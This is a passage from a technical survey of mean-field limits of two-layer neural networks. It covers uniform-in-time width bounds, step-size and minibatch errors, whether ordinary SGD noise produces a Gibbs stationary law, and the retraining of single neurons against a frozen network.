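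At about the same time, *Uniform log-Sobolev inequalities for mean field particles with flat-convex energy* (2024) proved a comparable result by a different method. It bounds $1/\kappa_N$ by $1/\kappa_*$ times a factor polynomial in $D$ and $q$, where $\kappa_*$ is the constant of the single-neuron measure $\rho_*$ and $q$ is the ratio of the interaction strength to $\kappa_*$. As Chewi and colleagues restate it, the bound requires $N$ to exceed $8q^3$, so the required width becomes exponential again if $\kappa_*$ is exponentially small. Their own bound holds for every $N$.

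### The errors due to finite steps and minibatches

During one step, a neuron moves with the gradient computed at its starting point. By the end of the step, noise has displaced the neuron by about $\sqrt{2\eta D/\beta}$ and drift has displaced it by order $\eta$. The squared error in the gradient is therefore of order $\eta D/\beta+\eta^2$. These errors accumulate for about one relaxation time, $\beta/\kappa$, before their effect decays.

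A 2023 theorem by Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda, in *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, has this form. In the version that Nitanda restates for exact gradients, the law $\nu_k$ of the neurons after $k$ steps satisfies

$$F_N(\nu_k)-F(\rho_*)\le e^{-\kappa\eta k/2\beta}\bigl(F_N(\nu_0)-F(\rho_*)\bigr)+\frac{C_1(\eta+\beta\eta^2)}{\kappa}+\frac{C_2}{\beta\kappa N}.$$

The assumptions are the same as in the exponential convergence theorem. The three terms are the remaining distance, the step-size error and the width error. Nitanda's argument improves the width error, but $\kappa$ remains in the other two terms.

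To keep the step-size error below $\varepsilon$, $\eta$ must be of order $\kappa\varepsilon$, so the number of steps is of order $(\beta/\kappa^2\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For neurons and targets bounded by 1, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, the guaranteed $\kappa$ is 0.0018. With the constants set to one, an accuracy of 0.01 then requires about 270 million steps of size about $2\times10^{-5}$. At $\beta=10$ the same calculation gives about $5\times10^{38}$ steps. The computing time therefore still depends on the log-Sobolev constant, although the required width no longer does.

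Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda also analyse minibatch gradients and methods that reduce their variance. Comparing the minibatch noise with the added Gaussian noise gives the size of the error. Let $s^2$ be the variance of one coordinate of a neuron's gradient over single examples. Each step adds minibatch noise with variance $\eta^2s^2/B$ and Gaussian noise with variance $2\eta/\beta$. Their ratio is $\beta\eta s^2/2B$, so the minibatch noise is negligible when $\eta$ is much smaller than $2B/\beta s^2$. For the earlier example with $\beta\approx34{,}000$, $s=1$ and $B=1$, this means steps much smaller than $6\times10^{-5}$. The resulting mean squared error in the linear network's output is of order $\eta/B$, the same order that De Bortoli and colleagues obtained over a fixed time when the step size shrinks with the width.

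### A sharper rate for a few neurons

The order $k/N$ for the dependence among $k$ neurons can be improved. In the linear network at equilibrium with $\lambda=0.1$, the relative entropy between the law of one neuron and $\rho_*$ is about $0.21/N^2$, or $2\times10^{-5}$ at $N=100$. Dividing the total relative entropy of 0.74 equally among the 100 neurons gives a much weaker bound of 0.0074.

Arnese and Lacker prove the order $k^2/N^2$ uniformly in time. They track how the relative entropy of $k$ neurons depends on that of $k+1$, which preserves information that a bound on the whole network loses. Earlier work had already established this rate for pairwise interactions, such as those from squared error. Their theorem extends it to interactions that depend on the distribution in more general ways, as with the logistic loss.

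The assumptions are severe. There must be added noise, and the forces must have six bounded derivatives. $G_N$ must be convex in the weights, with curvature at least $\lambda/N$, and the interaction must be weak compared with $\lambda$. The linear network satisfies the convexity condition for every $\lambda>0$, but its interaction is weak enough only for $\lambda>\sqrt3$. Since the sharp rate also holds at equilibrium for $\lambda=0.1$, the weak-interaction condition is probably an artefact of the proof, as Arnese and Lacker suspect. Convexity in the weights is a more serious restriction, because it fails even for the neuron $uwx$ when $\lambda<\frac12$. Arnese and Lacker leave open the case that matters for networks, where $G$ is convex in $\rho$ but not in the weights.

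### Uniform bounds without added noise

Ordinary SGD has no Gaussian noise to make it forget its errors, so something else must keep them from growing. Guillin, Nectoux and Stos (2026), in *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities*, use weight decay. They study SGD with one fresh example per step and $\eta=\alpha/N$ for a constant $\alpha$. Let $A$ bound the targets, $K$ the neurons' outputs and $S$ their slopes, and let $\ell$ bound the rate at which the gradient $\nabla_\theta\sigma_*$ changes with $\theta$. If

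$$\lambda>\lambda_\star=(A+K)\ell+S^2,$$

then two networks that see the same examples move closer together at every step. For each input, the output of the finite network stays within order $N^{-1/2}$ of its limit with high probability, with a constant that does not depend on time. This covers the width, the step size and the minibatch noise at once. The Wasserstein distance between the two parameter distributions has a much weaker bound, of order $N^{-1/D}$ for $D>2$. At $D=100$, halving that bound would take $2^{100}$ times as many neurons.

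With all four constants equal to 1, the condition is $\lambda>3$. For $\lambda=4$ and $\alpha=1$, the theorem applies to networks with at least 608 neurons. But weight decay this strong makes all the neurons in a network converge to one another. Any two of them are updated using the same errors, and when $\eta\lambda<1$ each step multiplies the distance between them by at most $1-\eta(\lambda-(A+K)\ell)$. The theorem is therefore uniform in time only in a regime where, after long training, the network computes the same function as a network with a single neuron.

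A different mechanism appears in Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*. They consider gradient descent without noise or weight decay, on networks with fixed output weights. The gap $\Delta_t$ between the real and the ideal neurons approximately obeys

$$\dot\Delta_t=D_t\Delta_t-H_t\Delta_t+e_t .$$

Here $D_t$ comes from the curvature of each neuron's own landscape and can amplify gaps. The term $H_t$ comes from the interaction between neurons and can only reduce gaps, while $e_t$ comes from having finitely many neurons and is of order $N^{-1/2}$. As the network's errors shrink, the landscape flattens and $D_t$ fades. Its size is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\mathcal L_t}$, where $\mathcal L_t$ is the infinite network's risk above the lowest achievable one. If $\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\mathcal L_t}\,dt$ is finite, the total amplification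 is finite too.

The source term could still move the parameters apart indefinitely, but a one-dimensional example shows why the outputs can remain close. Suppose the gap $X$ between parameters obeys $\dot X=-hX+\sqrt h\,\epsilon$ and changes the output by $\sqrt h\,X$. The gap tends to $\epsilon/\sqrt h$, but its effect on the output never exceeds $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $h=10^{-6}$, the parameters end up 10 apart, while the outputs differ by only 0.01. Glasgow and Bruna therefore bound only the difference in outputs, which they call weak propagation of chaos, and expect that a uniform bound on the parameter gap may not exist.

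If $\mathcal L_t$ falls at least as fast as $t^{-c}$ with $c>2$, the mean squared difference between the outputs is of order $N^{-\min(1,c/6)}$ at all times, up to logarithms and factors for the input dimension. The exponent comes from tracking this difference only until about $t=N^{1/6}$, when the infinite network's excess risk is at most $N^{-c/6}$. Gradient descent does not increase the loss afterwards, so both networks stay close to the target and hence to each other.

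Their theorem also covers finite steps and a finite training set of $n$ examples, which add terms of order $\eta^{1/2}$ and $n^{-1/4}$ to the squared difference, but it does not cover minibatches. The condition on the loss is an assumption about the infinite network, and it implies that some distribution of neurons represents the target exactly. In several synthetic problems with smooth enough targets, Glasgow and Bruna observed that the loss fell fast enough.

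### Fewer interactions per step

Each step also takes more computation when there are more neurons. Computing the force between every pair takes order $N^2$ operations per step. *Thinned Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (Chen, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to $N^{3/2}$ by letting each neuron interact with only about $\sqrt N$ representatives. An algorithm called kernel thinning selects the representatives at each step so that averages over them match averages over all the neurons to within order $N^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. If they were selected at random, the error would be of order $N^{-1/4}$.

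With added noise and bounded smooth neurons, kernel thinning adds an error of order $(\log N)^3/(\kappa N)$ to the uniform-in-time bound, while random selection adds an error of order $N^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an accuracy of 0.01 takes 100 neurons and 1,000 interactions per step with kernel thinning, compared with 10,000 neurons and a million interactions per step with random selection. (The paper gives a smaller number of neurons for random selection, but the amount of computation it states agrees with 10,000.) The factor $1/\kappa$ is a drawback because it brings back the exponential width requirement that Nitanda removed.

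In a test by Chen and colleagues with 12 parameters per neuron, a network with thinned interactions reached a lower test loss than the full algorithm for the same number of pairwise interactions. Ordinary training of a two-layer network doesn't need to compute these interactions individually. It computes $\hat y$ once for each of the $B$ examples and uses the error to update all the neurons, so a step takes on the order of $NB$ operations. Thinning should therefore help mainly where the pairwise interactions have to be evaluated directly, as in some problems outside neural networks that they also test.

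### The width for one per cent error

The table lists the error in each bound, omitting constants and logarithms. "Free energy" means the gap per neuron between the finite and infinite networks, and "output" means the difference between their predictions.

| Bound | Added noise | Main conditions | Error or requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, Theorem 5 | Yes | Bounded smooth neurons; limited period | $N$ and $1/\eta$ at least $e^{CT}D$ |
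| Chen, Ren and Wang | Yes | Convex $G$, log-Sobolev inequality | Free energy: $1/(\beta\kappa N)$ |
| Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda | Yes | The same, with finite steps | Free energy: $(\eta+\beta\eta^2)/\kappa+1/(\beta\kappa N)$ |
| Nitanda | Yes | Smooth convex loss; at equilibrium | Free energy: $K^2/2N$ |
| Arnese and Lacker | Yes | $G_N$ convex in the weights, weak interaction | Relative entropy of $k$ neurons: $k^2/N^2$ |
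| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Bounded smooth neurons, thinned interactions | Extra free energy: $1/(\kappa N)$ |
| Guillin and colleagues | No | Strong weight decay, $\eta=\alpha/N$ | Output: $N^{-1/2}$ |
| Glasgow and Bruna | No | Excess risk falls like $t^{-c}$, $c>2$ | Squared output: $N^{-\min(1,c/6)}$ |

Nitanda's bound has no unknown constant, so it can be used to calculate a specific width. If the neurons' outputs are at most 1 in size, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the finite and infinite networks at equilibrium is at most $1/N$, so 10,000 neurons are enough for a root-mean-square difference of 0.01. This number is the same for every $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $D$. For a free-energy gap of 0.01, 50 neurons are enough, since $1/(2\times50)=0.01$. For the same gap, the bound of Chen, Ren and Wang with $C=1$ requires 55,000 neurons at $\beta=1$ and $2\times10^{18}$ at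 $\beta=10$.

Even 10,000 neurons is a cautious estimate. In the linear network with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta=10$, the variance of a single neuron's output is 1, so the same argument gives 10,000. But the exact mean squared difference is $1/(11N)$, so about 910 neurons suffice. The bound is higher because it is based on independent neurons and does not account for how they partly compensate for each other's random displacements.

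## Whether the noise of ordinary SGD gives a Gibbs measure

The convergence theorems apply to SGD with added Gaussian noise that is independent for every parameter and equally strong in every direction, but practitioners rarely add such noise. Many accounts instead treat the errors in minibatch gradients as thermal noise, with a temperature proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. That temperature is well defined only for one special kind of noise, which minibatches seldom produce.

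### The effective temperature

Treat all the parameters of a network as one vector $\theta$, and let $L$ be the loss that SGD descends, so that each step subtracts $\eta$ times a minibatch estimate of $\nabla L$. (In the mean-field scaling $L=NG_N$.) Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, study the late stage of training, when $\theta$ stays near a minimum at $\theta=0$. They make four assumptions:

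- The error of the minibatch gradient is Gaussian with covariance $C/B$, where $C$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples.
- $C$ is the same at every $\theta$ near the minimum.
- The steps are small enough for a continuous-time equation to replace them.
- The loss is quadratic, $L(\theta)=\tfrac12\theta^{\mathsf T}A\theta$, with positive curvature in every direction.

One step adds an error with covariance $\eta^2C/B$, and a unit of time $t=k\eta$ contains $1/\eta$ steps. The parameters therefore follow

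$$d\theta=-A\theta\,dt+\sqrt{\eta/B}\;C^{1/2}dW_t .$$

Their covariance $\Sigma$ changes at the rate $-A\Sigma-\Sigma A+\frac\eta BC$, so the stationary law is a Gaussian whose covariance solves

$$A\Sigma+\Sigma A=\frac{\eta}{B}\,C .$$

The Gibbs measure $\exp(-\beta L)$ is also Gaussian, with covariance $(\beta A)^{-1}$. Substituting this for $\Sigma$ turns the left side into $2/\beta$ times the identity matrix. The two laws therefore agree only if $C=c\,I$ for some number $c$, and then

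$$\frac1\beta=\frac{\eta c}{2B}.$$

This is the effective temperature. With $c=1$, a step size of 0.01 and one example per step, $\beta$ is 200. Doubling both the step size and the batch size leaves $\beta$ unchanged. Momentum, which carries over a fraction $m$ of the previous step, replaces $\eta$ by $\eta/(1-m)$, so the common choice $m=0.9$ raises the temperature tenfold.

A fifth condition is equal noise in all directions, which Mandt and colleagues do not assume because they wanted to approximate a Bayesian posterior as closely as SGD allows. If $L$ is the average negative log-posterior over $n$ examples, the posterior is $\exp(-nL)$. The best constant step size, measured by relative entropy, makes the effective temperature equal to $1/n$ when $c$ is the average noise variance per parameter. For $n=10{,}000$, $B=100$ and $c=1$, that step size is 0.02. In a linear regression on wine-quality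 data, the measured covariance of the parameters was close to the solution of the covariance equation, which supports the Gaussian approximation but not the Gibbs form.

### Noise that differs between directions

Minibatch noise tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. This holds for squared error if the errors $y-\hat y$ near the minimum have mean zero and variance $s^2$ and are independent of the inputs. The gradient for one example is $-(y-\hat y)\nabla\hat y$, so its covariance is $C=s^2\,\mathbb E[\nabla\hat y\,\nabla\hat y^{\mathsf T}]$. Without weight decay, the curvature matrix $A$ is $\mathbb E[\nabla\hat y\,\nabla\hat y^{\mathsf T}]$, because the term with second derivatives of $\hat y$ averages to zero, and so $C=s^2A$.

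Now take a quadratic loss with curvature 1 in one direction and 10 in the other, and let $C=\gamma A$. The covariance equation separates into one equation per direction:

$$2h\,\Sigma_h=\frac\eta B\,\gamma h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Sigma_h=\frac{\eta\gamma}{2B}\quad\text{for }h=1\text{ and }h=10 .$$

The parameters have the same variance in both directions, but $\exp(-\beta L)$ requires ten times as much variance in the flatter one, so no choice of $\beta$ makes the distributions match. The effective temperature is ten times as high in the sharp direction, which therefore contributes ten times as much to the average loss. At a single temperature, each direction would contribute $1/(2\beta)$. The stationary distribution is still a Gibbs measure, but for a quadratic loss with equal curvature in both directions instead of the actual loss.

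Huang and Deng warn that the proportionality between noise and curvature can be a poor approximation in practice. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026), Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues trained a language model with 6.6 million parameters to a reference point, started 50 independent SGD runs from there, and measured how far the runs spread along the 20 sharpest directions. The variance levelled off at about the same value whatever the curvature, and that value grew in proportion to the step size. Under a Gibbs measure, the variance would be inversely proportional to the curvature. Ignashin and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Yu Feng and Yuhai Tu that deviates even further from a Gibbs measure, with smaller fluctuations in flatter directions.

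Rescaling the gradient can restore the Gibbs form. Mandt and colleagues show that if SGD multiplies each minibatch gradient by $\frac{2B}{n}C^{-1}$ instead of by $\eta$, the stationary law is exactly the posterior. In the example this makes the step in the sharp direction ten times smaller. For a large network, $C$ is too big to store or invert, and it usually has no inverse. The deviations of the $n$ training examples' gradients from their average sum to zero, so the noise at any given $\theta$ spans at most $n-1$ directions. With 10,000 examples and 100,000 parameters, at least 90,001 directions receive no noise. Mandt and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of isotropic noise in such cases.

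### Steps of finite size

The continuous-time equation is not necessary for a quadratic loss. In a direction with curvature $h$ and noise variance $c$, one step multiplies the parameter by $1-\eta h$ and adds an error of variance $\eta^2c/B$. The stationary variance $v$ satisfies $v=(1-\eta h)^2v+\eta^2c/B$, hence

$$v=\frac{\eta c}{2Bh}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\eta h/2}.$$

The first factor is the continuous-time value. The second exceeds one by a third at $\eta h=0.5$, doubles the variance at $\eta h=1$, and becomes infinite at $\eta h=2$, where gradient descent itself turns unstable. Because it depends on $h$, a change of temperature cannot absorb it. For curvatures 1 and 10 with $\gamma=1$, $B=1$ and $\eta=0.05$, the variances are:

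| Law | Curvature 1 | Curvature 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs measure with $\beta=40$ | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| SGD, continuous-time formula | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| SGD, actual steps | 0.0256 | 0.0333 |

The sharper direction now has the larger spread, whereas under the Gibbs measure it would have the smaller. The continuous-time formula underestimated the measured variance in the language model too, and by more at larger step sizes.

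The curvature of the loss also varies from one minibatch to the next. If it has mean $h$ and variance $\Gamma$, and the gradient at the minimum has variance $d$, Ignashin and colleagues find

$$v=\frac{\eta d}{h(2-\eta h)-\eta\Gamma},$$

while the continuous-time approximation has $2h-\eta\Gamma$ in the denominator. Fitting a single slope to data with standard normal inputs, one example at a time, gives $h=1$ and $\Gamma=2$, because the curvature for an example is $x^2$. The variance is then finite only for $\eta<2/3$, but the approximation puts the limit at $\eta=1$. At $\eta=0.8$ it predicts a variance of $2d$, although the true variance grows by 32% or more at every step.

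### Noise that depends on position

Every single-example gradient of the squared error contains the factor $y-\hat y$, so the noise weakens as the fit improves. A one-dimensional calculation shows the effect on the stationary law. Let $D(\theta)$ be the noise variance at $\theta$ for one example per step. Setting the probability flow to zero gives

$$L'p+\frac\eta2(Dp)'=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p(\theta)\propto\frac1{D(\theta)}\exp\Bigl(-\frac2\eta\int\frac{L'(\theta)}{D(\theta)}\,d\theta\Bigr).$$

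For constant $D$ this is the Gibbs measure with $\beta=2/(\eta D)$. If instead the noise is proportional to the loss, $D=cL$, the integral is $\frac1c\log L$ and

$$p(\theta)\propto L(\theta)^{-1-2/(\eta c)} .$$

The density is a power of the loss instead of an exponential. A rise in loss from 0.001 to 0.01 therefore lowers it by the same factor as a rise from 0.1 to 1, whereas under $\exp(-\beta L)$ the second rise would change the exponent a hundred times as much as the first. Huang and Deng describe a result by Mori and colleagues that the escape rate depends on the logarithm of the loss barrier, so the time needed to leave a valley follows a power law, where Langevin dynamics would give the factor $e^{\beta h}$.

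If the network can fit every example perfectly, the formula no longer gives a probability density, because it is not integrable near zero loss. All the probability then concentrates on the perfect fits. Each example's gradient is zero there, so SGD without weight decay stops. Adding fresh random errors to the labels at each step keeps it moving, and in some models the parameters then drift slowly along the set of perfect fits towards points where a curvature-dependent penalty is lower.

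Position-dependent noise can also produce heavy tails, meaning that very large deviations are far more common than under a Gaussian law. In the slope-fitting example at $\eta=0.8$, the average of $\log|1-\eta x^2|$ is about $-0.47$, so a typical step shrinks the deviation and a stationary law exists. But an occasional large input enlarges the deviation, often enough to make the variance of that law infinite, even when the inputs and label errors are both Gaussian.

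Some researchers have proposed that the gradient noise in deep networks is itself heavy-tailed and follows a Lévy process, which makes sudden long jumps. Under such noise, the time to escape a valley would depend mainly on its width rather than the height of its walls, unlike in dynamics that lead to a Gibbs measure. Huang and Deng consider this unsettled. The heavy tails may instead come from position-dependent noise, as in the slope example, and one study of language models traces them to the uneven frequencies of words.

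### Detailed balance and circulating currents

At equilibrium, Langevin dynamics in a fixed landscape has no net flow of probability anywhere. Physicists call this detailed balance, because the flow between any two states is equal in both directions. With one parameter, any stationary distribution with no escape to infinity also has detailed balance, since a steady current on a line cannot loop back. With two or more parameters, probability can circulate while the distribution stays fixed, so detailed balance can fail.

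Under the four assumptions of Mandt and colleagues, the net flow at $\theta$ has velocity

$$\Bigl(\frac{\eta}{2B}\,C-A\Sigma\Bigr)\Sigma^{-1}\theta .$$

It vanishes everywhere only if $AC=CA$, which means that the noise and the curvature share the same principal directions. The example with $C=\gamma A$ satisfies this, so its stationary law has detailed balance without being $\exp(-\beta L)$. To break it, keep the curvatures 1 and 10 but let the noise in the two directions be correlated:

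$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both parameters again have variance $\eta/2B$, now with a correlation of 0.36. The flow follows ellipses of constant density around the minimum and would complete a circuit in 3.6 units of time, or about 360 steps at $\eta=0.01$. Weaker noise shrinks the ellipses but does not slow the circulation.

Pratik Chaudhari and Stefano Soatto drew attention to such motion in their 2018 paper *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles for deep networks*. A limit cycle is a closed path that a system keeps following. A single run in the quadratic example has no such path, since it would fall to the minimum without noise. Only the average flow circulates. When $C$ varies with $\theta$, its principal directions generally change from place to place, and there is no reason to expect them to match those of the curvature.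 Huang and Deng therefore describe trained networks as in a non-equilibrium steady state. They note that the currents may help SGD explore wide valleys, and that most rigorous results about them still rely on the continuous-time approximation.

Any positive density $p$ equals $e^{-\Phi}$ with $\Phi=-\log p$, so calling such a law "Gibbs" is informative only if $\Phi$ has a known relation to the loss.

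### The long-run law of SGD

A theorem by Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, provides such a relation without assuming a quadratic loss, Gaussian noise or continuous time. They consider SGD with a fixed small step on a loss whose critical points, where the gradient is zero, form finitely many connected pieces. In the long run, the fraction of time that SGD spends near piece $i$ is approximately proportional to

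$$e^{-E_i/\eta},$$

so the step size acts as the temperature. Every saddle point or local maximum receives exponentially less time than some local minimum.

The energies $E_i$ come from the cost of moving against the gradient. For isotropic Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, a path $\gamma$ has the cost

$$\int\frac{\|\dot\gamma+\nabla L(\gamma)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\,dt .$$

Following the gradient downhill has zero action. The uphill path with the least action is the same route in reverse, with $\dot\gamma=\nabla L$, and its action is $2/\sigma^2$ times the increase in loss. $E_i$ is determined by the tree of transitions that connects every other piece to piece $i$ with the lowest total action. With isotropic noise, $E_i=2L_i/\sigma^2$, where $L_i$ is the loss on piece $i$. This gives a Gibbs law over the whole landscape with $\beta=2/(\eta\sigma^2)$, which corresponds to the same effective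 temperature as in a single valley.

With other noise, the favoured minimum may not be the lowest one. Suppose two wells on a line are separated by a barrier. The left well is 1 deep with noise variance 1, and the right well is 2 deep with noise variance 4. The effective barrier to leaving is $2\cdot1/1=2$ for the left well and $2\cdot2/4=1$ for the right, so SGD spends about $e^{1/\eta}$ times as long in the shallower well, or 22,000 times as long at $\eta=0.1$. Azizian and colleagues also treat noise whose variance is proportional to the loss, and find that the flatness of a minimum then affects the energies more than its depth does.

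The theorem requires noise in every direction at every point, but minibatch noise cannot meet this condition when there are at least as many parameters as training examples. The theorem also determines probabilities only to leading exponential order. At $\eta=0.01$, an error of 0.05 in an energy changes the predicted fraction by a factor of about 150, so the effect of differences in valley width can be smaller than the error.

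SGD may also take too long to reach its long-run distribution. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) considers isotropic Gaussian noise of variance 1, for which the temperature is $\eta/2$. Near a minimum in $d$ dimensions, the noise adds about $d\eta/4$ to the loss, so getting within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss requires a step size of order $\varepsilon/d$. At the resulting temperature, crossing a barrier of fixed height takes time exponential in $d/\varepsilon$.

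Shrinking the step size during training can avoid this. Suppose the loss is a sum of $d$ separate double wells, each with a depth difference $\Delta$ and a barrier of height $h$ above the shallower well. At temperature $\Delta/(2\log d)$, each coordinate is in the wrong well with probability about $1/d^2$, so probably none is. Crossing to the deeper well takes time roughly $d^{2h/\Delta}$, which is polynomial in $d$. Reducing the step size then lets SGD settle at the bottom. Ozgul and colleagues prove such a polynomial bound for functions that split into small independent blocks, under a further technical assumption that carries results for the diffusion over to SGD. A neural network's loss does not split in this way. Also, if the step size shrinks to zero, there is no stationary law to compare with a Gibbs measure, and where training ends depends on where it began.

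### Comparisons with Bayesian sampling

The Bayesian posterior has the form of a Gibbs measure, with the training loss as the energy and a prior distribution over parameters as an additional factor. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that SGD samples a distorted version of it, in which regions that are harder to reach receive less weight. Two numbers describe each region. The learning coefficient $\ell$ measures its geometry: the volume of parameters with a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks like $\varepsilon^\ell$, so a small $\ell$ means a large volume of good parameters. The spectral dimension $d_s$ measures movement: the volume that SGD has reached after time $t$ grows like $t^{d_s/2}$. The local steady state is then

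$$p(\theta)\propto e^{-L(\theta)/D_\xi},\qquad D_\xi=\xi^{\,2-2\ell/d_s},$$

where $\xi$ is the length scale over which one averages the motion. Each region thus has its own temperature $D_\xi$, and raising $p$ to the right power recovers the likelihood part of the posterior.

The exponential form follows almost immediately from assuming large batches, an approximate steady state, and noise that acts as a single number $D_\xi$ within each region. The last assumption rules out the direction-dependence that prevented a Gibbs measure in the two-dimensional quadratic. Whether harder-to-explore regions are hotter or colder depends on the choice of scale $\xi$. If $\ell/d_s=2$, the temperature is 4 for $\xi=0.5$ but $\tfrac14$ for $\xi=2$.

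In the main test, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical small networks on a synthetic data set of two interlocking crescents and sorted the solutions into clusters. They compared each cluster's share of the solutions with its share under stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which approximates the posterior. Uncorrected SGD favored one cluster, but after the correction with $\xi=0.5$ the relative entropy between the two sets of shares was only 0.009. They chose $\xi$ to fit the observed distribution, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Their 2026 abstract restricts the claim to plain SGD and to a local steady state "if it exists".

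The largest comparison is of the functions that trained networks compute, not their parameters. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons a million times, from different random starting points, to separate even from odd handwritten digits. They recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images. Of the $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible sets of labels, a few tens accounted for 90% of the runs. The same few dominated a million samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior, and the probability of a given set under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under the posterior. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Agreement was similar with other data sets, architectures and variants of SGD.

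This is strong evidence that SGD and Bayesian sampling favour the same functions, but it does not test for a stationary law. Training stopped after the first pass through the data with no classification errors, long before the parameters could have become independent of their initial values. Differences between runs came largely from those initial values. Mingard and colleagues also sampled functions using the neural tangent kernel, which involves no minibatch noise. These functions had an average error of 1.69%. SGD found all of them, but about a third of SGD runs produced functions that the kernel sampling missed. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from the map between parameters and functions, as Mingard and colleagues conclude, rather than from SGD noise acting like thermal noise.

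### Is SGD Brownian motion?

Ignashin and colleagues describe SGD as deterministic motion in a landscape that changes with every minibatch, and reject the picture of a particle shaken by random forces in a fixed landscape. They expand the exact equation for the distribution of the parameters in powers of $\eta$. The $\eta^2$ term contains the mean square of the minibatch gradient, which is the noise variance plus the square of the average gradient. The usual Langevin equation keeps the noise variance but drops the squared average, although both are of the same order. This omission accounts for the factor $1/(1-\eta h/2)$.

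Part of Ignashin and colleagues' objection concerns notation. They point out that Langevin noise scales with $\sqrt\eta$ and minibatch noise with $\eta$, but when the temperature is itself proportional to $\eta$, the Langevin noise in one step also scales with $\eta$. They accept that the continuous-time description is correct for infinitesimal steps, and at $\eta h=0.05$ its error is less than 3%. Their correction is substantial for sharp directions and large steps.

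They also find that SGD keeps spreading along nearly flat directions, with variance growing in proportion to the number of steps, and conclude that no stationary law exists there. But Langevin dynamics would also spread, since $\exp(-\beta L)$ has infinite total mass along a perfectly flat line. If the direction has a slight curvature of $10^{-4}$, relaxation at $\eta=0.01$ takes about a million steps, and in a shorter run slow relaxation looks the same as none. The stronger evidence against the Gibbs measure is the equal spread they measured along the sharp directions.

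### One source of noise for all neurons

The self-consistent Gibbs measure $\rho_*$ requires independent noise for each neuron as well as the right temperature, but minibatch noise is shared by all the neurons. In the linear network, the data term cancels from each neuron's deviation from the average, so without added noise only weight decay acts on the deviations. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the deviations shrink by a factor of $e$ every thousand steps, until all the neurons are at the same point, which fluctuates around $a/(1+\lambda)$. Under $\rho_*$, the deviations would have variance $1/(\beta\lambda)$. Of the $N$ independent directions in parameter space, minibatch noise gives a nonzero temperature only to the average and leaves the other $N-1$ at temperature zero, whatever the step size and batch size.

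SGD noise displaces nonlinear neurons at different positions differently, so they need not collapse in this way. But the displacement from a given example is a smooth function of a neuron's position, so each step smoothly deforms the distribution of neurons, whereas independent noise diffuses it. The entropy term in the free energy comes from this diffusion, so the proof of convergence to $\rho_*$ does not carry over to ordinary SGD. Sampling $\rho_*$ at a chosen temperature requires adding independent noise.

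## What the limit predicts about the neurons of a trained network

In a wide network at equilibrium under noisy SGD, the neurons are nearly independent draws from $\rho_*$. A neuron retrained with the rest of the network in place should therefore follow the same distribution, and a random subset of neurons should compute nearly the same function as the full network. Runs from different starting points should also reach the same distribution, and at low temperature the Gibbs formula restricts the shape of the function that a ReLU network can learn. Ordinary SGD does not sample $\rho_*$, but some of these predictions require much weaker assumptions and also hold for ordinary SGD.

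### Retraining neurons one at a time

If we freeze a trained network with parameter distribution $\rho$ and train one new neuron against it by noisy SGD from a random start, the neuron's law converges to the proximal Gibbs distribution $\pi_\rho$. The new neuron has the usual weight $1/N$, so it barely affects the output and its landscape $\Psi(\cdot;\rho)$ stays fixed. Only $\rho_*$ equals its own proximal Gibbs distribution, so separately retrained neurons reproduce the original distribution only if the network was at equilibrium. This approach is known in physics as the cavity method, which studies one particle against the rest of a system.

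Vaintrob and Greenspan (2026), in *Mean field sequence*, ran this test on a wide two-layer network with two-dimensional inputs, unlimited data and a bounded activation. Each neuron had two input weights, so they could plot it as a point in the plane. After joint training, the points formed a cloverleaf. They then froze the network and trained 2,048 single neurons separately, each on the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. These neurons formed the same cloverleaf, and a network built from them had a very similar loss to the original network.

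The linear network of the earlier sections shows why neurons trained on the network's errors add up to the network itself. For $a=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the trained network has slope 0.909 and leaves an error of 0.091. One neuron among many cannot remove this error, so the neuron grows until weight decay balances the pull of the error. This happens on average at $0.091/0.1=0.909$, which is the slope of the network.

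The test is sensitive because it multiplies any deviation from equilibrium by ten and reverses its sign, as in the diverging iteration described earlier. Vaintrob and Greenspan also tried a wrong background, taken from a network closer to the kernel regime, and the retrained neurons did not match it.

Separate training removes any coordination between neurons, but this should raise the risk of the linear network only slightly. With $\beta=10$ and 2,048 neurons, the mean squared fluctuation of the slope is about 0.00004 after joint training and 0.00049 for independent neurons. Weight decay alone causes a risk of 0.0083, so the network of retrained neurons should have a risk only about 5% higher than the jointly trained network.

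Without added noise, the prediction can fail completely. If the linear network's neurons start from a standard normal distribution and train without noise or weight decay, they end up with mean 1 and the network makes no errors. The frozen landscape is then flat, so new neurons stay where they start and their average output is close to zero. With weight decay but no noise, a new neuron moves to a minimum of the frozen landscape. If there are several minima, the new neurons may divide among them differently from the original ones, which moved while the landscape was still changing.

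### Removing neurons at random

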